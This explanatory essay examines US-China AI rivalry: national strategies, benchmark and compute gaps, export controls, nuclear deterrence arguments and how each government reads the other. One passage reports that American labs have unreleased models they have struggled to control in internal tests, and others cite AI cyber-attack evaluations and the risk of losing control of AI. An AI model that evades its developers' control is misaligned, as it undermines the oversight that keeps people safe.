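# The United States and China in AI: competition, mistrust and the prospects for mutual deterrence

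## What are the United States and China competing for in AI?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and each government wants those systems to make its country richer, strengthen its armed forces and increase its influence abroad. AI has also become a topic for summits. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists it among the topics of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026.

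Commercial rivalry between large economies is ordinary, but people who study war have taken an interest in this one because AI might become powerful enough to change which country can coerce which. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite writers who think that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could take over the world. They themselves warn that the mere possibility could set off an arms race. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States could take over the world this way, they would have to choose between accepting American supremacy and resisting it while they still could. American leaders would face the same choice if China pulled ahead.

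### What each side hopes to gain

The Trump administration set out the American aims in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compared the task to winning the space race. According to the plan, whichever country has the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning roughly its developers, suppliers and users, will set the technical standards that everyone else follows and gain the economic and military benefits. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, who defined the goal as market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" is all the layers that an AI service needs. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* similarly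 lists what the country means to export, "from chips to models to standards".

Chinese leaders write more about development than about dominance. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told every province and ministry to spread AI through industry, science, consumption, public services and government. It wants adoption of the newest smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls AI an "international public good", promises to help poorer countries build up their own AI, and wants the United Nations to be the main place where governments settle the rules.

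China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, takes a harder tone. It warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and speaks of securing the initiative in "fierce international competition". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to make the country a global leader in AI. It also notes that many researchers found the plan confident, whereas five years earlier Chinese science officials had mostly worried about catching up.

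Some people on the American side specifically want to build human-level AI before China does. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire it, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The Chinese plan mentions the same goal only briefly, in a phrase about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" at the end of a list of research topics, and in a short entry about a "brain-inspired" general intelligence system.

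### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains each contributor's own definition. Most of these include human-level performance on valuable tasks, a broad range of such tasks and some ability to work without supervision. The lack of an agreed test is one reason a few researchers think AGI has already arrived while others expect it in years or decades.

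Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the American government now uses a nearly identical term for AI in general. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new name covers exactly what federal law already counted as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including a program that recommends films. The government's page on *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for dominance "in super intelligence", but this is the 2025 plan's wording almost word for word under the new name, so it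 is not evidence that the government has decided to build machines that outthink everyone.

The route from AGI to superintelligence that worries strategists most is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research and the research produces still better systems. The loop could extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday use, which would slow progress. The disagreement matters a great deal for the rivalry because Kahl and Mitre put China's best models only months behind the American ones. A gap of months means little in most technologies, but in an intelligence explosion it could mean facing a rival with far better AI.

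Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in a model, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. Answering each user request also takes compute, so a developer's supply limits both how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run at once. If AI systems come to do most AI research, compute will also limit the size of the research workforce.

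Some developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, secret and let customers use the model only through the company's servers. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publication is in practice irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. China's State Council encourages this kind of openness and wants Chinese open-source projects to gain international influence. When a foreign company builds its products on a free Chinese model, the American stack loses a user.

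### Who competes, and why chips are the point of leverage

Private companies build the leading American models. Kahl and Mitre name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the frontrunners, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the data-centre construction and Nvidia designs the most sought-after chips. China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, and the online retailer Alibaba. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC manufactures chips. Beijing steers its companies more openly than Washington does. Under the five-year plan, the state is to coordinate the layout of computing centres, study the case for "ultra-large-scale" ones and draw leading firms into national research projects.

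Treating the United States and China as single players is a simplification. The American government does not own the laboratories on which its position depends and may not know what they are about to achieve. Kahl and Mitre advise it to watch Silicon Valley as well as China to avoid surprises.

Export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a government licence, give American officials one strong means of slowing China down. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most advanced AI chips bound for China and to the machines for making such chips, and has revised the rules several times. Some of its partners have adopted their own controls. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University discussion of the Chinese plan, describes the aim as "stemming China's access to advanced semiconductors".

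Advanced chips are much easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and a thief can copy a finished model. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can carry out some of the steps in producing them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. A handful of governments acting together can therefore restrict the supply. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, Kahl judges compute to be America's most significant advantage and estimates that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%.

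He and Mitre partly credit the controls for the American edge in models. The controls also give China a reason to do without American suppliers. Both Chinese documents call for home-grown hardware, with the State Council seeking breakthroughs in AI chips and the five-year plan an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. But DigiChina's editors point out that Chinese ambitions in high technology go back decades, so the controls don't fully explain this push.

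### Three contests under one word

The AI "race" between the United States and China includes at least three contests: to build the strongest model, to spread AI through the economy, and to put it to military use. Kahl and Mitre count five races. They add the competition for users in other countries, which extends the economic contest abroad, and a "race to the bottom", in which everyone is tempted to cut corners on safety to move faster.

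A country can lead in one contest and trail in another. Building the strongest model depends mainly on compute and a few thousand gifted researchers. Economic adoption depends on factories, hospitals and offices changing how they work. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has fallen behind in manufacturing, where China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. Economic adoption is also the contest with the least reason for fear, because a more productive Chinese factory does not make an American one less safe.

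The United States and China are also competing over military uses of AI, which include sorting intelligence, making faster decisions in combat and operating weapons with little human direction. Chinese writers call this "intelligentised" warfare, and analysts at the defence publisher Janes read China's new five-year plan as giving priority to the army's move towards it. The plan promises faster work on "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and on means to counter them, as well as a better channel for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. According to Kahl and Mitre, American security agencies buy slowly and get no early access to the newest models, which limits the military benefit of having the best models in the country.

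Another weakness of the comparison with the space race, according to an essay in Lawfare, is that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, while AI has no such endpoint. This seems right for economic and military use, where each side can go on improving for decades. For the strongest model, it depends on whether the first country to set off an intelligence explosion would gain a lead that nobody could close. Such a lead would be very like a finish line. Kahl and Mitre doubt that this would happen, because they expect powerful models to become widely available, so that the advantage of getting there first "may not prove decisive".

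### The vocabulary of deterrence

Scholars take most of their ideas about this rivalry from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by threatening to punish the act or to make it fail. American planners could use both methods to discourage a surprise Soviet attack on their nuclear missiles. They buried some missiles in hardened silos and kept others on submarines at sea so that an attack would probably not have disarmed the United States, which is deterrence by denial. They could also threaten to devastate the Soviet Union in return, which is deterrence by punishment.

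Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, applies the same distinction to attacks on AI projects. A government can deter them by denial, concealing and hardening its data centres, or by punishment, threatening to retaliate. Punishment works badly when the victim cannot identify the attacker, which may be the case after a cyberattack or covert sabotage. (One much-discussed proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, instead uses the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance.) Mueller adds a gentler method, making peace more attractive to the rival through openness or shared technology.

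The threat of nuclear punishment depends on a country's second-strike capability, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survive it. When both sides have this capability, neither can start a nuclear war without risking its own destruction. This is the core of strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first or by rushing to arm. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could undermine second-strike capability by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat these uses of AI.

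A country can weaken stability without meaning to when steps it takes for its own safety make another country feel less safe, a problem known as a security dilemma. For example, in its plan, China promises to strengthen its "strategic deterrence forces", which include its nuclear weapons, to ensure "global strategic balance and stability". An American planner would read that as an intention to build more missiles. AI makes the problem worse because outsiders can count missiles from satellites but have no comparable way to measure how good a rival's models are or what it uses them for.

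The gravest danger is a preventive attack, made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Historians and political scientists since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and an intelligence explosion would be a very fast shift. Mueller warns that even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it feared its rival was about to gain that ability.

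### Three possible outcomes

The rivalry could go in three broad directions. The two governments might show restraint, by agreement or independently, and forgo some actions that would give them an advantage, such as a training run that would alarm the other side or an attack on its data centres. They might escalate, answering each other's controls, thefts and deployments with harsher measures and, in the worst case, sabotage or war. Or a stable balance might form among several AI powers, with no country far enough ahead to dominate the rest and none with much to gain from striking first. These outcomes can overlap. For instance, the two governments could compete fiercely for customers and chips and still keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

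## How large is the American lead, and could it threaten China's survival?

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. They differ mainly because researchers test different abilities at different times. Nearly all the tests use models that are already available to the public.

### The gap in points and months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Every model that has topped the index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and the leading Chinese models about 145, a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April.

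The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend line, so a seven-month lag equals roughly eight points. For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. This is a reasonable estimate of the national gap because the strongest open-weight models come from China, though the national gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better closed model. At the usual rate, an eight-point gain would take seven months rather than four, so the top score was probably rising faster than before.

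The gap also changes sharply with every release. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's recent flagship in a popular ranking and cost 40% less to use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead "may have collapsed far faster than expected". But *On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to an unofficial ECI estimate that put the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November then announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the old record, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). By the end of the month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*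 (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

### Why some rankings show a near tie

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 said the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

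Stanford's percentage compares ratings on Arena, a website where people see two answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. This share depends on the difference in points, so a percentage gap between two ratings is a poor guide to how far apart the models are. When Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for coding the visible part of websites, it had 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is also a lead of 3%, and Kimi K3 should win about 57 votes in 100. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* calls this lead "a wide margin".

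Voters are also poor judges of work that is too hard for them. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, Kimi K3 got about 39% right, while some American models came close to 90%.

Government testers have found a clearer gap. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models. On 70 narrow tests, the best open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that take many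 steps, which are closer to what an AI system would have to do to carry out research by itself.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On another test, with 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about half the time, and Kimi K3 never did. These results are preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network. They roughly agree with a later estimate by Mantell and Stewart (2026), who wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

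A lag of four to nine months fits most of this evidence. It is longer in hard mathematics and shorter, or absent, in everyday coding and conversation.

### What the scores leave out

An average hides differences between the leading models. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Lee also gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166. Two points equal nearly two months of progress at the usual rate, so a change of that size is weak evidence of a real shift.

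High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong tested newer models in November, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An American lead of eight points may therefore be less useful to American companies and soldiers than it seems.

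The American lead may be larger than public comparisons show, because they leave out unreleased models. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble controlling them in internal tests. Chinese companies may also have models in reserve, but the lead is larger than it appears if American companies hold theirs back for longer. A model that its own developer struggles to control would be an unreliable weapon, so it is unclear how much of that lead anyone could use.

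The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Kahl's estimates of the two countries' shares imply a ratio of seven to one. *US vs China*, an anonymous website, cites a March 2025 Epoch AI count with nearly the same ratio, the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. That count is old and covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Neither figure measures how well engineers use their chips, and Chinese engineers must use theirs well if they can stay within months of their American rivals with a seventh as many.

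### How a lead of months could become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. An eight-point lead on an index is not such an advantage. Those who fear one expect an intelligence explosion, in which the leader widens its lead and uses its better AI to develop new weapons that could eventually deprive its rival of a second-strike capability.

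Many experts consider the speed-up plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least a 50% chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if developers keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down.

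The measurements don't yet show an explosion. The ECI's top score rose in a straight line for two years, and a single result above that line in November isn't enough to establish a new trend. But a straight line doesn't rule out feedback, because nobody knows how many index points correspond to a doubling of research speed. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that AI still needs a lot of human help with research, though the study tested the tasks of a small research group, not AI engineering.

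If the speed-up does come, a lead of only a few months could amount to years of progress, which is why strategists worry about it. Suppose the American lead is seven months, and AI makes research ten times faster once it passes some threshold. When a Chinese developer reaches that threshold, it is still seven months behind, but in those months the American developer has made as much progress as it would have made in almost six years at the old speed.

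The Chinese developer would also speed up, but whether it caught up would depend largely on compute. If AI systems do the research, a country with seven times the compute can run many more of them. China would have time to respond to each advance before the next if the speed-up were gradual, or if experiments took a fixed time regardless of the researcher's ability.

### Copying and theft

So far the gap has not widened, even though developers on both sides now use AI to write code. One reason may be that the follower can learn from the leader through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of doing this with an Anthropic model. *On Kimi K3* says distillation clearly helps explain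 Kimi K3's quality but is "nothing close to the whole story".

Distillation works only if the copier can query the model. If American companies keep their best systems for internal use, Chinese developers will have to rely on their own ideas, published research or spies. According to Rendall and colleagues, some writers think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A thief who took a model's weights would get the finished product without paying to train it.

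Stealing a model would close the gap at first, but not necessarily for long. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and the victim would keep improving its own version. If progress were ten times faster than today, a stolen model would be as outdated after one month as a ten-month-old model is now. Espionage therefore narrows the gap a lot when progress is steady, but would narrow it less in an intelligence explosion, unless the spies could steal continuously.

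### From better AI to better weapons

A country also has to turn its AI into something soldiers can use. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects this to take time. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small questions about production and teach an army to fight in a new way. At each stage, people with different interests and information would have to agree. Fearon suspects that the largest military benefit will go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, and that how well a country does this will depend more on its government and society than on AI.

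China's lead in manufacturing puts it in a good position for that part of the contest. The delays Fearon describes would also give Chinese planners a chance to detect a new weapon before it is deployed. But if an AI system finds a flaw in an enemy's software, its owner can use it at once without having to manufacture anything, so cyber operations are the most likely source of a sudden military advantage.

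### Could AI take away China's nuclear deterrent?

Fearon also makes the fullest case that even a very large lead in AI would leave nuclear deterrence in place. Before nuclear weapons, an army generally had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. That is why North Korea is quite secure against invasion, despite having a tiny economy and 7% of America's population. By the same reasoning, the United States would still be unable to conquer China even if AI made the American economy enormously larger.

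He compares war without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He sees a crisis between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with better forces, and a Chinese government fighting for its existence would care more than almost anyone.

To escape this, the United States would have to destroy China's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them in flight. AI might help with a disarming strike by combining data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers. The attacker would then have to destroy all of them at about the same time, along with the bombers and any hidden stockpiles. Fearon objects that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. An AI system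 could run simulations, but without real data to check them against, no leader could know whether the predicted chance of success was correct.

The defender could make the task even harder by building decoys and by moving its launchers at random, which no predictor could anticipate, however intelligent. It could also put missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy vessels couldn't follow them. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that there are some problems in combining sensor data that no computer could solve, however well programmed.

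He thinks missile defence is even less promising. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and he thinks that as their number grows, tracking them all soon becomes too hard for any computer. Decoys would make defence much harder still. A missile shield would also push the opponent towards other means of delivery. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence.

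That leaves attacks on the command system, through which leaders send orders to their nuclear forces. Governments already keep much of this equipment off outside networks, and Fearon expects them to separate it more thoroughly as the threat grows. He adds that a disabled command system can recover, so an attacker would have to launch a physical strike or overthrow the government before it did.

### Where Fearon's case is weaker

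Fearon mostly treats the disarming strike and the missile shield as separate problems, but an attacker could combine them, and then neither would have to be close to perfect. If a strike destroyed 90 of 100 missiles and a defence stopped nine in ten of the rest, one would get through on average. Fearon could reply that a single missile can still destroy a city, and that the attacker would be guessing at both percentages. These risks should deter a cautious government, but the weaker side cannot be sure how cautious its enemy will be in a desperate crisis.

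Another difficulty is that countermeasures take time, because submarines and launchers depend on the same slow manufacturing that delays new weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that rushing to restore deterrence would create its own dangers. His conclusion holds for "well-postured" nuclear forces, and China's arsenal is much smaller than America's. China has promised to strengthen its nuclear forces, which is the kind of response he predicts.

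He also sets aside AI abilities for which he has no answer. He concedes that nuclear forces would not save a country if AI could brainwash its leaders, but he thinks no useful discussion of policy is possible once people may imagine any ability. Someone who expects superintelligence to go far beyond present science will find this unsatisfying, but it is up to that person to say which ability would overcome decoys, random movement and a lack of data.

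Even if Fearon is right about the engineering, Mueller's warning about attacks launched out of mistaken fear still applies. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about crises, when each side has little time to check whether its fears are justified. Fearon himself considers a planned, unprovoked strike unlikely and sees more risk in each side's fear of the other once a crisis has begun.

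On this evidence, the present American lead does not threaten China's survival. Released Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones, a gap far too small to let the United States find every Chinese submarine. A much larger lead, if it came quickly, might put part of China's deterrent in doubt for a few years. It could also affect a war over Taiwan well before it endangered China itself, since Fearon expects better targeting to help most in fights over limited territory.

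### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

An advantage can appear suddenly, and two American companies gave a small example on 5 December 2026. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

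After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The companies and the agency saw no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also do not break RSA-2048, which is common in online finance, according to a Financial Times report that the news site Bloomingbit summarised.

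This advance required no manufacturing, so American officials could act on it as soon as they learned of it, before the rest of the world knew it existed. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. A less open government or company might have said nothing and used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages. A Chinese planner cannot tell from outside whether American agencies are doing so anyway.

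The case also gives reasons to expect such an advantage to fade. Two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that the ability comes from reaching a certain level of AI rather than from one lucky idea. If Chinese developers are four to nine months behind, they might find the same weaknesses between April and September 2027. It could take them somewhat longer because the American models were unreleased. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Slower organisations, in China and elsewhere, would be exposed for longer.

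The finding bears on one weak point in nuclear deterrence. Orders to submarines and some mobile launchers must travel by radio or sound, and those signals need encryption. Fearon anticipated the problem and suggested adding printed tables of random codes, which the sender and receiver hold in advance. If each code is truly random, as long as the message and never reused, an eavesdropper has no pattern to exploit, however good their mathematics. The finding also does not help anyone locate a submarine or stop a missile.

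It is too early to judge Beijing's response, but Chinese officials were already uneasy about American models with strong cyber skills. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that China promotes open AI to the world but privately fears Mythos, a closed model it cannot use. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

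The first danger on Chen's list was to "political security", by which Chinese officials chiefly mean the Communist Party's hold on power. He warned that hostile forces were using generative AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. Nuclear missiles offer little protection against that. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade a whole population of a single view, and expects it to increase distrust and division instead. That would still alarm a party that governs partly by controlling what people read.

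## How does each government read the other's intentions?

When Chinese engineers train a stronger AI model, or American officials block a shipment of chips, the other government has to guess at the reason. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways to interpret a rival's actions. In the spiral model, the rival arms out of fear and threats make matters worse, whereas in the deterrence model it arms out of ambition and concessions make matters worse.

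### Fear or ambition

In the spiral model, two governments can become enemies even if neither wants to attack. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that the other side knows it too, so when the other side arms in reply, its motives seem hostile. Each government mistakes the other's fear for aggression and builds more weapons, which adds to the fear. Some historians explain the start of the First World War this way. Under this model, a government that faces a frightened rival should reassure it.

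The deterrence model assumes a rival that wants more than it has and looks for weakness. If its opponents concede something small, it expects them to concede something larger, and it eventually demands something they will fight over. The usual example is Hitler, who took more territory after Britain and France let him have part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. A government facing such a rival should stand firm early.

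A Chinese government that feared American AI would start by building data centres, paying for chip factories and modernising its army, and so would one that hoped to dominate the world. Jervis also stressed that people fit new information to what they already believe. An official who has decided that China is aggressive can treat a friendly gesture from Beijing as a trick.

The choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose an American official puts the chance that Chinese leaders want dominance at *p*. Let *S* be the harm from a needless spiral if the United States stands firm against a China that is only frightened, and *D* the harm from falling under China's power if it gives way to a China that is ambitious. Firmness is the better choice if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *D*). If the official thinks domination would be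 nine times as bad as a spiral, firmness is the better choice whenever *p* is above 10%.

Talk of a decisive strategic advantage raises *D*, so it pushes officials towards firmness even though it gives them no new information about China. Rendall and colleagues in effect reply that officials underestimate *S*, because a race could end in nuclear war or in people losing control of AI altogether.

Some evidence can still distinguish fear from ambition. If one country gives up something valuable as a concession, a frightened rival should relax a little, while an ambitious one should accept the concession and carry on as before. If a country began its build-up before its rival did anything threatening, fear of that rival cannot fully explain it. What a government gives up is also better evidence of its intentions than its speeches, which are easy to make.

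The type of weapon a government builds is often a clue to its intentions as well, since an anti-aircraft battery is of little use to an invader. AI mostly removes this clue, because a model that finds flaws in software lets its owner either repair them or exploit them.

### How American officials describe China

In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its advice makes most sense if China might otherwise acquire AGI first. The original Manhattan Project grew partly out of a similar fear, that Germany would build an atomic bomb. German scientists never came close to building one, but American officials learned this only late in the war.

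In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. A month later OpenAI told the American government that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025) collects these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that politicians and companies use them to resist regulation. For example, the House of Representatives voted that May for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though the ban never became law. Supporters said the country would lose the race to China without it.

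The 2030 date that OpenAI cites comes from China's State Council, which said in 2017 that the country should be the world's main centre of AI innovation by then. The first broad American controls on AI chips came five years later, so fear of the controls cannot explain the goal. This slightly supports the view that China's aims are ambitious. But plenty of governments want to lead in an important industry, and the United States already led in this one.

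American statements grew blunter with the 2025 action plan, which called for "global dominance". In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, praised measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". The next month, during a public argument about whether to slow AI down, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China.

By November Trump sounded different. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said in September that talks with China aimed to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Lonergan reports. This suggests that Bessent was not certain of Chinese intentions.

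The administration has also acted more mildly than it has spoken. It has loosened the export controls more than once and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. If its leaders believed that China was close to a superintelligence that could decide the balance of power, selling it better chips would be reckless. The sale is easier to understand if they see a contest for customers, which is how David Sacks defined the race. It may also show that officials disagree and have not settled the matter.

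### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, examines the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence and hopes to use it to gain lasting dominance. He concludes that this idea "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim still allows for plenty of ordinary competition. Chinese companies could be fighting hard for customers, and the Chinese army could be buying AI as fast as it can, without anyone in Beijing planning to use superintelligence to dominate the world.

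Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval but are slightly more cautious, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese leaders also do not talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first.

They suspect that some Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and stand to gain from subsidies and light regulation. In earlier arms races, groups with inside knowledge and something to sell overstated what the enemy was doing. This is a reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but the claims may still be true, since a company can also profit from a real threat.

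What Chinese leaders tell their own officials provides better support. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about Mythos in a September 2026 essay for a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Cowhig (2026) translated the essay into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen calls for an "application-oriented approach", with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement. This is consistent with the "AI+" programme, which sets targets for adoption, and with the five-year plan, which has only a few words about general AI.

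China's emphasis on using AI is more convincing than a slogan because it takes up scarce compute. According to Chen's figures, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and together they used over 140 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Processing each one takes compute, and China has perhaps a seventh as much as the United States. China's leaders have still told every ministry and province to find more uses for AI, whereas a government that wanted superintelligence above all else would have good reason to save its chips for the most ambitious laboratories.

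*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's AI policy to the country's long habit of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. When Beijing opened a new underground line in 1984, one station had a mural of 8,000 porcelain bricks celebrating papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder. A country with this outlook would want to be good at AI whatever the United States did.

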